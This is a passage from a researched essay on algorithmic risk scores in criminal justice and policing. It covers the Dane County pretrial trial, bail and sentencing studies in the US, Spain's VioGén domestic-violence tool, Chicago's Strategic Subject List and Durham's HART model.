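To find out whether the printout improved decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were wrong. If a commissioner releases someone who then misses court, the mistake shows up in the records. But if a commissioner sets cash bail for someone who would have come to court anyway, the mistake stays hidden, because nobody can observe what that person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the decisions they want to evaluate determine which outcomes they can see.

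Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, met the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans that its staff had approved (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). He could check whether borrowers the software would have refused had repaid, but he had no records to check its decisions to lend to people the staff had refused.

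The behaviour of released people may not show how jailed people with the same score would have behaved, because judges also act on things that the tool doesn't record. If a judge jails one of two people with identical scores because of something said in the hearing, the two may not be equally risky.

A randomised trial gets around part of the problem. Everyone who would come to court if released on a signature bond falls into one of two groups:

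would come to court = (got a signature bond and came) + (got cash bail but would have come)

Researchers can count only the people in the first bracket. But because the trial assigned printouts at random, the total on the left should be the same share of cases with and without one. If the first bracket shrinks when commissioners have the printout, the second must have grown by the same amount. The trial can therefore show whether the printout changed the number of people who got cash bail unnecessarily, though not the number itself.

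Imai and colleagues' counts allow a rough version of the calculation. Without the printout, 487 of 943 people got a signature bond and made all their court dates, compared with 484 of 948 with it. That share fell by just over half a percentage point, so the estimated share of unnecessary cash bail rose by the same amount. The share who got a signature bond and missed court rose from 23.1% to 23.3%. Both changes are in the wrong direction, but they are so small that chance could easily explain them.

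Ben-Michael and colleagues did this more carefully by adjusting for people's characteristics, and repeated it for new arrests and new violent crimes. They found no statistically significant change in either kind of error, overall or by race or gender. They also found no clear evidence that commissioners with the printout were better at choosing when to override it.

The trial was unlikely to find a large effect. If the printout changed only one decision in 18, it would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by less than six percentage points, even if every change corrected a mistake. The result is good evidence against a large improvement, but not against a small one.

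### Would the tool have done better alone?

If commissioners had been overriding good advice, the county might have done better to let the PSA decide. Nobody tried this, so Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out the best and worst results it could have had. They knew how people had behaved when a commissioner released them against a recommendation of cash bail. For people the commissioner didn't release but the PSA would have, they considered every possible outcome.

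Even on the assumptions most favourable to the PSA, following it automatically would have meant more unnecessary cash bail. Which system is better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with releasing someone who misses court. If it is at least 1.63 times as bad, the commissioners were clearly better. Below that ratio, the results are inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better.

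This doesn't quite show that the scores were worse than the commissioners' judgement. The researchers tested the recommendation, which also depends on Dane County's own framework. A framework that recommended cash bail less often might have done better with the same scores. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, and its output was also harsher than the commissioners' decisions. That result is weak evidence of how newer models would do.

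### The final report

Those analyses used about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, using cases from all 30 months and following people for two years. It confirms that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

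The printout had no significant effect on later outcomes. Police arrested 28% of the people in the printout group for a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. Missed court dates, new violent crimes, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial a "null result", which is fair for outcomes but not for decisions. Because of the printout, some people probably had to find bail money and others probably avoided it.

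Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the PSA didn't predict well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference. They estimate that for about 95% of people, the commissioner's choice of bail didn't affect whether they would misbehave.

The first-year data fit the second explanation. About 31% of people with signature bonds missed a court date, compared with 33% of those with cash bail of up to $1,000. The rate was much lower, 15%, only for people with bail above $1,000, presumably in part because many of them stayed in jail. Commissioners may have given cash bail to riskier people, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bail, but it offers little evidence that small bail amounts get more people to court.

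If bail rarely changes what people do, a better prediction can't help much, and "error" is a slightly odd word for what Ben-Michael and colleagues measured. They count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have missed court on a signature bond, even if the person pays the bail and misses court anyway.

*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo, announced that Dane County would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The county did not wait for the trial's results, and the final report came out four years later.

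### Before and after: Mecklenburg, Virginia and Kentucky

Most other evidence comes from comparing courts before and after they adopted a score, which makes it harder to tell what caused any change. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County in North Carolina released more defendants after its reforms, with no rise in missed court dates or new charges. But the county had already been using another risk score, and it changed other policies when it switched to the PSA, so those policies may have produced the results.

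Virginia gave judges a risk score in 2003 to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study of it by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges often overrode the score and that its influence shrank over time. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient treatment than the score recommended. Being Black predicted longer sentences, which may indicate bias.

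An override for a young offender is harder to interpret. Youth raises a person's risk score, but many judges think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. A judge who gives the 19-year-old a shorter sentence may still agree with the score about the risk, so it would be a mistake to count the override as a failed prediction. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the score every time would have led to fewer people in prison, shorter sentences and slightly more reoffending. They treated this estimate as tentative because they had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score.

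Kentucky went further with a 2011 law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. In both states, then, judges relied on the score less as they got used to it, contrary to the worry that they would rely on it more.

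### When overrides help

The value of frequent overrides depends on whether judges know something that the score leaves out. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied this using cases that courts had randomly assigned to 62 bail judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in this study, some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others did worse.

The researchers then collected details from the case files that the algorithm hadn't used. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. Both groups used extra information, but only the better judges chose useful information. With 62 judges, this evidence is only suggestive. Still, it implies that telling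 all judges to override less, or all of them to override more, would probably make some judges' decisions worse.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the strongest case for the algorithm in their 2018 study of New York bail decisions. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so judges had less room for other good reasons. The researchers trained a machine learning model on past cases and used differences between judges to deal with selective labels.

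Suppose that courts assign cases at random, and that out of every 100 defendants a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 80. If the model picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, 80 remain, the same number the strict judge released. The court knows how all 80 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge.

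Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that using the model could have cut either misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no change in misconduct. Strict judges had jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treating low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous.

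This seems to conflict with the Dane County results, where the PSA alone would have been harsher than the commissioners and no more accurate. But the New York researchers used a more complicated model trained on local cases, while the PSA is a national points system with nine factors. They also simulated a court in which the model decides, while the Dane County commissioners received the score only as advice. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing those judges' decisions where they went wrong was an improvement, but whether replacing every decision would be better depended on how much weight one gives to each kind of error. The 24.7% gain is therefore better read as a sign of how much room there is for improvement than as a forecast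 of what a court would get by buying a risk score.

### Experiments with volunteers

Laboratory studies also suggest that algorithmic advice has modest effects. In these studies, researchers can give people advice they know to be right or wrong, which no court would allow. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw an algorithm's advice and changed their prediction in 7% of cases. In another, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found that people who saw a risk score made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, though its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race.

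Whether people see an AI's answer before or after making their own judgement seems to matter. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which volunteers judged legal cases from witness testimony with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who gave their own judgement first were closer to what the testimony supported than people who saw the AI's answer first. When it was right, seeing its answer first helped in the smaller experiment, but the effect was not statistically significant in the larger one. This is evidence of automation bias, and it suggests a simple remedy of having officials write down a provisional decision before they look at the score. But volunteers have less at stake than a judge, usually have less experience, and have no one present to argue with them.

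### How far the reassurance goes

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too heavily on risk scores. This is a reasonable reading of the court studies, because judges often override the scores. The scores have a small effect on their decisions, and in Virginia that effect shrank.

A high override rate doesn't rule out automation bias. A commissioner could reject half of the recommendations for cash bail and still accept the ones that resulted from a typing error. To detect this bias, researchers would need to know which outputs were wrong and whether the official had the information to notice. The Dane County trial didn't include planted errors, and adding them would have been unethical with people's liberty at stake.

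The evidence also covers only a few tools, nearly all of them in American courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research suggesting that workload and a person's style of thinking affect how people respond to automated advice, so results could differ even between two courts that use the same tool. Police work is even less like the settings studied. At a bail hearing in Dane County, a defence lawyer could object to a recommendation, and the commissioner had years of practice at making the same decision without a score. An officer acting on an automated flag often has neither safeguard. In Spain, where police use software to rate the danger to victims of domestic violence, officers rarely change its rating.

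## VioGén: police risk scores for victims of domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, police use software called VioGén to estimate how likely the man is to attack her again and to decide how much protection she gets. Unlike American pretrial scores, which can put a defendant in jail for no good reason if they are too high, VioGén scores do the most harm when they are too low, because the victim may then get too little protection.

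Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007. Police use it everywhere in the country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. According to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which contains the current rules, police had by then made more than 7.1 million assessments covering over 831,500 women.

### From complaint to score

A police officer fills in a form with about 35 risk indicators, including whether the man used a weapon, whether his threats have got worse in the past six months, and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave. The officer marks each one yes, no or not known. Under the rules, officers should check the woman's account against witnesses, relatives and documents where they can. She should not leave the station before the program produces a score, but the officer can redo the form for up to 72 hours, until the police report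 goes to a judge.

The program adds up the weights of the indicators that are present. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes how the developers built an earlier version of the form. They followed 3,907 victims from late 2015 to April 2016, using 60% of the cases to set the weights and 40% to test them. A total above 21.886 counted as medium risk, above 34.715 as high and above 45.284 as extreme.

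The developers chose these thresholds so that few dangerous cases would fall in the bottom level, most serious cases would be rated medium or above, and police would have the resources to protect the number of victims in each level. Whether a case is rated "high risk" therefore depends partly on how many officers Spain has.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that a 2017 study by the developers found an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8, which is at least as good as the American pretrial tools. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation that estimates the risk of homicide. It can raise a woman's risk level automatically and mark her case "of special relevance" to warn the judge that the violence could become lethal.

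### What each level brings

Each level comes with a set of protective measures. Under the current rules, police must provide the measures for a woman's level and the levels below it, and may add others.

| Level | Main police measures | Time limit for each reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | 60 days if a court has ordered protective measures, otherwise 90 |
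| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home, workplace and children's schools; company at court if there may be a risk | 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

Until 2025 there was also a level below "low", usually translated as "negligible" or "unappreciated". Most women get a score near the bottom of the scale. In 2021, according to Eticas, 87% of active cases were rated negligible or low, and fewer than 1% were rated high or extreme.

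Officers can raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover, but they can't lower it. This is a sensible precaution, since a woman could be killed if her level were wrongly lowered. But because officers can only raise the level, every correction they make creates more work for the police.

### How judges use the score

The police report gives the judge and prosecutor the risk level and the answers used to calculate it. Like the judge in the Loomis case, they can see the inputs but can't recalculate the result. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén and works for the ministry, declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula.

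Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, says VioGén is one of several things she uses to assess danger (BBC, *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*). She sometimes grants restraining orders to women with negligible or low scores, and sometimes sees no danger when the score is medium or high.

Figures for the region of Navarre from the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy suggest that she isn't unusual. In February 2025, 1,626 of the region's 1,956 active cases had a restraining order in force, but only 384 were at medium risk or above. At least 1,242 cases therefore had an order despite a negligible or low score, so a low score doesn't rule one out. The figures don't show how often judges refuse an order, because police can close low-risk cases that have no court order, and some scores may have fallen after the judge decided.

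In other cases the score counted against the woman. In 2018 a psychologist in Castellón asked a judge to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had assessed the risk as low. Seven months later the husband killed both girls. The score estimated the risk of another attack on the mother, so it was weak evidence about the children even if it was accurate. The 2019 update added a warning for cases in which children may be in danger.

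### Killings after a low score

The New York Times investigated VioGén in 2024 and reported the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. VioGén rated her as low risk and the police accepted the score. A few days later she got a restraining order, but according to her family and friends, her husband largely ignored it and moved to within 500 metres of her home. Her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the beating, her husband stabbed her to death.

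By the time of the article, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén since 2007. The ministry would not disclose their scores. The newspaper instead used judicial reports from 2010 to 2022 that gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed. Of those scores, 55 were negligible or low.

VioGén's scores do seem to carry some information about who is in danger, even though 56% of the 98 deaths were in cases scored negligible or low. Those levels made up about 83% of all active cases in 2024. The other 17% of cases accounted for 44% of the deaths. On these figures, a woman with a medium score or above was roughly four times as likely to die as a woman with a lower one. The comparison is crude, because it compares deaths over 12 years with cases at a single moment, and a woman's level often falls as her case goes on. Extra protection may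 also have saved some women with high scores, which would make the tool look worse than it is.

The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also argues that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. The 247 women were about 0.03% of the 814,000 whom police had assessed.

Because the base rate is so low, very few of the women flagged by the homicide calculation would be killed. According to Eticas, the developers reported that it flagged 84% of the cases that ended in homicide and 40% of the others. They also reported that 19% of flagged cases ended in homicide, which implies that about one in ten cases in their sample did. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.03%, it would flag some 326,000 of the 814,000 women. About 1 in 1,600 of those flagged would be killed, and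 it would miss about 40 of the 247 women killed. In Navarre, 1,025 of the 1,956 active cases were marked as being of special relevance, which is more women than police can guard around the clock.

Repeat violence is a fairer test of the scores than homicide because it is much more common. According to ministry figures reported in The Star, about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of women with a low score reported being harmed again. The levels are in the right order, but "negligible" is a bad name for a risk of one in twelve. A woman who hears it may take fewer precautions, and a judge may see less need for a protection order.

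A risk score cannot help a woman who is unknown to the police. Of the 990 women killed by partners or former partners since 2007, 743 never had a VioGén score.

### Do officers accept the score too easily?

Critics often point out that officers accept VioGén's score about 95% of the time. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona, which predates the current form and the homicide calculation. Zurita Bayona also contributed to the ministry's book on VioGén, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas. Officials gave the New York Times roughly the same figure in 2024, but the article doesn't explain how they measured it.

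Officers can only raise the level, so the figure means they didn't raise it in 95% of cases. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it in place and is counted as accepting it. The rate therefore can't be compared directly with override rates among American judges, who can depart from a score in either direction. Officers are also supposed to raise the level only because of something the form leaves out. If the form covers most of what they know, they should rarely raise it.

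The figure would be evidence of over-reliance if officers often had good grounds to raise the risk level and didn't. Stefany González Escarraman's case looks like an example. In 2016 she told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her and thrown objects, one of which hit their three-year-old child. After an interview of about five hours, VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to measure the risk adequately and protect her.

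Hemid's case suggests a different problem. Neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but both told the New York Times that police never interviewed them. Police noted in their report that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. If the officer knew nothing that contradicted the score, the problem was a failure to check it against evidence beyond Hemid's own account, rather than automation bias.

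Women may also leave things out because they are afraid or ashamed. Luz, from a village in southern Spain, repeatedly got a low score because she didn't tell the police everything, and some of the officers knew her personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

Officers with too many cases have less time to find such information. A police union told the newspaper that in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. But Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts. Researchers could do so by giving specialists a sample of old case files without the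 scores and counting how often they would have chosen a higher level.

### Has VioGén reduced repeat attacks?

The ministry defends VioGén mainly by saying that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. López Ossorio says that Spain would have more homicides and violence without the system.

The fall in repeat attacks is hard to attribute to the score. Spain changed its laws on violence against women in 2004, and if more women began to report less severe violence, the rate of repeat attacks could fall without anyone becoming safer. There was also no control group, because it would be unethical to leave some women without protection for an experiment. VioGén also gives police across the country a shared record of each case, reminds them to contact the woman again, and commits them to specific measures, which could prevent attacks even if the score were poor.

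López Ossorio told the BBC that further violence is much less likely once a woman has reported a man and is under police protection. That may well be true, but it supports protecting women who report abuse rather than using the score. To justify the score, the ministry would need to show that police prevent more attacks by using it to allocate protection than by relying on their own judgement or a simple checklist.

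### The Eticas audit

Eticas first contacted the ministry in 2018 and offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free. The ministry never accepted the offer or gave Eticas the data. Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors, therefore carried out what Eticas calls an adversarial audit, using information from outside the system.

The researchers interviewed 31 women who had been through VioGén and two representatives of the foundation, and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer while in shock. About 35% had never learned their score. Eticas recruited the women through the foundation and acknowledges that they aren't representative, but the interviews are good evidence of how a form can end up with wrong answers.

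The statistical part is weaker. Eticas examined 126 homicides from 2009 to 2019 in which the woman had previously reported the man, and counted 71 as "false negatives" because she had no protection order. A judge decides whether to grant such an order, so a missing order doesn't mean VioGén gave a low score. Eticas concedes that its data reflect the whole system, including the judge's decision.

Its conclusions are less careful, stating that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to murdered women without children. The basis for this claim is that only 6 of 21 such women had protection, compared with 48 of 100 mothers, but the data contain no scores. With only 21 women in one group, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

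Eticas also says that only one woman in seven who went to the police in 2021 received protection. But it counts only women who scored medium or above, which leaves out those with a low score and a restraining order, of whom there were many in Navarre. Eticas further claims that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford. The developers did consider resources when they set the thresholds, but under the current rules the thresholds don't change as the system runs, so a budget cut wouldn't automatically lower anyone's score.

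On the BBC, López Ossorio dismissed the audit, asking how anyone could interpret the data without access to it. This is a fair criticism of the statistics, but his own ministry refused that access. He also worries that an outside audit could endanger the women whose cases are on file. Having auditors work on the ministry's own computers, with names and addresses removed from the data, would avoid much of that risk.

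### VioGén 2 and Protocol 2025

The ministry replaced the old platform with VioGén 2 in October 2024, according to the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics* (2025). New police rules, Protocol 2025, took effect in mid-2025. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officials called this a long-planned update.

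The most visible change is the removal of the "negligible" risk level. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior acknowledges that the label did not match reality, since some women who had it later suffered serious attacks. Cases that would once have been rated negligible are now rated low, and police reassess them at least every 90 days, or every 60 if court measures are in force. The new name is more accurate, but the measures at the lowest level are still mostly advice and occasional contact.

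Other changes may do more to improve the score. VioGén 2 has new indicators and recalibrated weights, and draws on more police, court and prison databases. It uses no machine learning, unlike VeriPol, another Spanish police tool. In cases of special relevance at medium or high risk, officers must now wait at least seven days before the first reassessment, so that the risk level doesn't drop suddenly at a dangerous time.

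Protocol 2025 also requires officers to try to reduce the number of "not known" answers, and to explain to each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. It describes the officer as making the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. But officers can still only raise the level, so they cannot lower one they think is too high.

Early results are too few to judge the reform. The Comunidad de Madrid, the capital's regional government, found that three of the last four women allegedly killed there by partners or former partners since October 2025 had a low score. It has asked for an in-depth review of the questionnaires. The new low level combines the old negligible and low levels, which together made up about 85% of cases nationally in late 2024, so three out of four is close to what one would expect even if the scores were unrelated to who was killed.

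### Is the score a hidden decision?

Sanz Gallardo (2026) argues in *AI that suggests solutions*, an article in the Italian legal journal *Questione Giustizia*, that VioGén's recommendations are binding in practice even though officials are formally free to disagree. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value seen. A second is standardisation, because each risk level is tied to a set of measures and busy officers have little reason to depart from them. The third is opacity, which Loomis also objected to in COMPAS.

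Sanz Gallardo then extends the argument to judges. In Sanz Gallardo's view, judges can decide freely only if they are free from pressure and can understand and question the information they receive. If the police report includes a danger level from a system they can't examine, the program has shaped their view of the case before they start to think about it. Sanz Gallardo considers this a threat to judicial independence and to the right to a fair trial, and wants any such information to be comprehensible, verifiable and audited.

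The evidence for anchoring is weak. Sanz Gallardo relies on the 95% figure, which could also mean that officers had no grounds to raise the level. Sanz Gallardo also writes that 55 of 247 murdered women had a negligible or low score, but the New York Times had scores for only 98 of them. An officer sees the first score only after filling in the form, so it can't have influenced the original interview, though it could influence later interviews and the judge.

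The point about standardisation is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. A victim with a low score gets a list of phone numbers and a call some weeks later unless an officer finds a reason to do more. The evidence on whether the score influences judges is mixed. The judge in Escarraman's case cited it, but many women in Navarre had a restraining order despite a low score.

Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted in The Star, thinks people should decide before they see the AI's answer, as the experiments with volunteers suggested. Under Protocol 2025, the program assigns a level first, and the officer may then raise it. If officers recorded their own estimate first, the ministry could see how often they lower it after seeing a lower one from the program.

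## Lists of predicted offenders: Chicago and English police forces

VioGén scores a man only after a woman has reported him. Some police forces have searched their records for people likely to be involved in serious crime, including people whom nobody had recently accused of anything. Chicago built a list of such people to prevent shootings, and police in England have built tools that score suspects, known offenders and children.

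### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began using a risk score to find people likely to become a "party to violence", meaning someone who shoots another person or gets shot. The stated purpose was to prevent violence by having police and outreach workers visit people at high risk and connect them with social services.

The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how the score worked. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions, the first five of which were called the Strategic Subject List (SSL). The fifth used eight inputs:

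- how often the person had been shot;
- how often they had been the victim of a serious assault;
- their age at their latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher;
- whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling;
- arrests for weapons offences;
- arrests for violence;
- arrests for drugs;
- gang affiliation.

Chicago's scores ran from 10 to 500 and covered the next 18 months, according to Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago’s Disastrous “Crime Prediction” Experiment*. The sixth version stopped using drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted people into tiers.

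The later versions scored everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. This could include someone arrested for speeding. Shooting victims with no arrests were left out because the police had no identification number for them, even though the tool was meant to protect people from being shot. In 2016 the head of the department, Eddie Johnson, said that 1,400 people drove the city's gun violence. If he was right, that was about one person for every 285 who had scores two years later.

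### The RAND evaluation

RAND researchers Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the first version, a 2013 pilot, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The pilot list was much shorter, with 426 people, and their names went to local police commanders. The department chose the people with the highest estimated risk, so the researchers could not compare them with a randomly chosen group. Instead they used propensity score matching, which compares listed people with unlisted people whose records gave them a similar chance of being on the list. They also looked for a change in the city's homicide trend, interviewed police leaders and attended police meetings.

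Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group, and the pilot had no visible effect on homicides in the city. But listed people were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects in unsolved shootings.

Matching can only account for what is in the records, so the listed people may have been more dangerous in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But then they would probably have been shot more often too, and they weren't. Both results are consistent with police paying them more attention.

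When RAND published its report, the department said it was already using the fifth version. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General, so the department had no evidence that the newer scores worked better.

### How a prevention list becomes a list of suspects

The score combined the risk of shooting someone with the risk of being shot. A person could get a high score because they had been shot twice, and an officer who saw only the number might take them for a likely gunman.

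The department made this mistake easy to make. Every officer could look up the scores, and from March 2015 arrest reports mentioned them. Commanders could use a high score as one of ten criteria for a programme in which police and prosecutors worked to "detain, convict, and incarcerate" repeat offenders. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, police also used the scores to choose targets for raids and arrests. Even the preventive visits could harm the people visited, because a police order allowed harsher charges if they were arrested again.

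Some officers also misunderstood who was on the list. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander told the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General that the figure was about 95%, and an intelligence officer said everyone with a score was in a gang. An officer who believed that would treat any score as evidence of gang membership.

Arrests could then feed back into the scores. Suppose two men with similar records live near the scene of a shooting, and detectives search only the one with the higher score. They find a gun and arrest him. The weapons arrest raises his score the next time the researchers calculate it, while the other man's score stays the same even if he also had a gun. The arrest still counts if prosecutors drop the charge, because the model did not distinguish arrests from convictions. If detectives had instead arrested him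 for the shooting, the department could have counted this as a correct prediction, even though the list helped cause the arrest.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on software that predicts where crime will happen, which shows that loops like this can increase police attention in places that already get too much of it. Nobody has measured how strong the loop was in Chicago. It must have been slow, since the department left the SSL scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019, but this also meant that police were using scores that were more than two years old. The inspector general's staff also found records of people committing crimes after their recorded date of death.

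Chicago stopped using the scores on 1 November 2019. The immediate reason seems to have been money. The department had told the inspector general in August that it would end the programme, and its federal grant ran out in September. It had no plan for running the model without the grant and had never obtained the algorithm from the university. The inspector general published his criticisms in January 2020, too late to have caused the closure, though his review was already under way when the department decided to end the programme.

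### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) on people it had just arrested. At that point a custody officer decides whether to hold, bail or prosecute the suspect, or to deal with the case out of court. HART predicted whether, in the next two years, the suspect would commit a serious offence (high risk), only less serious offences (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Oswald, Grace and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018) that suspects rated moderate risk could be eligible for Checkpoint, an alternative to prosecution meant to reduce reoffending.

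HART is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts a case by a series of questions, such as whether the suspect is under 25, and ends in a forecast. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, describes how the developers grew 509 trees from about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012, giving each tree a random selection of cases and of the 34 predictors. HART gives the forecast that the most trees reach. The trees contain over 4.2 million decision points. Durham could have published them all, unlike the secret formula behind COMPAS, but few people would have been able to follow them.

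Durham police considered the worst error to be rating someone as low risk who then committed a serious offence, so the developers gave that error more weight in the model than a false alarm. Urwin tested the model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, which the developers had not used to build it.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence followed | Only less serious offences | No offence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
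| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% | 51.0% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
| All | 11.9% | 48.4% | 39.8% | 100% |

HART's forecasts were correct 62.8% of the time, down from an estimated 68.5% on the data used to build it. Forecasting moderate risk for everyone would have been correct 48% of the time. Only 34% of high-risk forecasts were correct. HART gave a high-risk forecast to just over half of the suspects who went on to commit a serious offence, compared with 73% in the original data.

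Urwin stresses that only 2.4% of low forecasts preceded a serious offence, well below the rate of about 12% for all suspects, so Durham could be "98% sure" of avoiding its worst case. But Checkpoint was for people with a moderate forecast, and nearly 10% of them went on to commit a serious offence (about 730 cases, compared with 108 in the low group). About 1,800 high forecasts were false alarms, which could deny suspects the chance to avoid prosecution.

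The counts of serious offences are doubtful. Urwin looked at three of the 108 cases in which a low forecast preceded a serious offence. Police took no further action in two of them, and a court found the suspect not guilty in the third. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happened, but they show that the test counted some arrests that never led to a conviction. In the third case, 198 trees voted for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so two more votes for moderate would have produced a tie. An officer who saw only the "low" forecast would not have known how close the vote was.

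Urwin worked with Durham Constabulary, and the thesis supervisor, Geoffrey Barnes, had helped to build HART. The evaluation used data that were new to the model, but it was not independent of the people responsible for HART.

### Postcodes and police intelligence

One of HART's predictors was the area where the suspect lived. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that Durham was criticised for using sociodemographic data. The objection is that two suspects with identical records could get different forecasts because of their addresses, and that an area's arrest rate partly reflects its poverty and how heavily police patrol it.

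In HART's defence, no single predictor decides a forecast, and an address may help predict risk. Whether that justifies using postcodes depends on how much accuracy the model would lose without them. Urwin notes that adding a predictor may improve a random forest only slightly. Durham could have tested this by building the model with and without postcodes and comparing the errors.

HART also counted the intelligence reports police held on a suspect, a predictor that has attracted less attention but may be worse. It did not consider whether the reports were true, so an officer could raise the count by passing on a false rumour. People with a high forecast had 71 reports on average, compared with fewer than two for people with a low forecast. If a high forecast leads officers to watch someone more closely and file more reports, the next forecast may be high partly because of the last one.

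### What officers could do with HART

The custody officer always made the final decision. This mattered because HART used only Durham's own records, while officers could look up convictions elsewhere in the country and warnings about a suspect's mental health.

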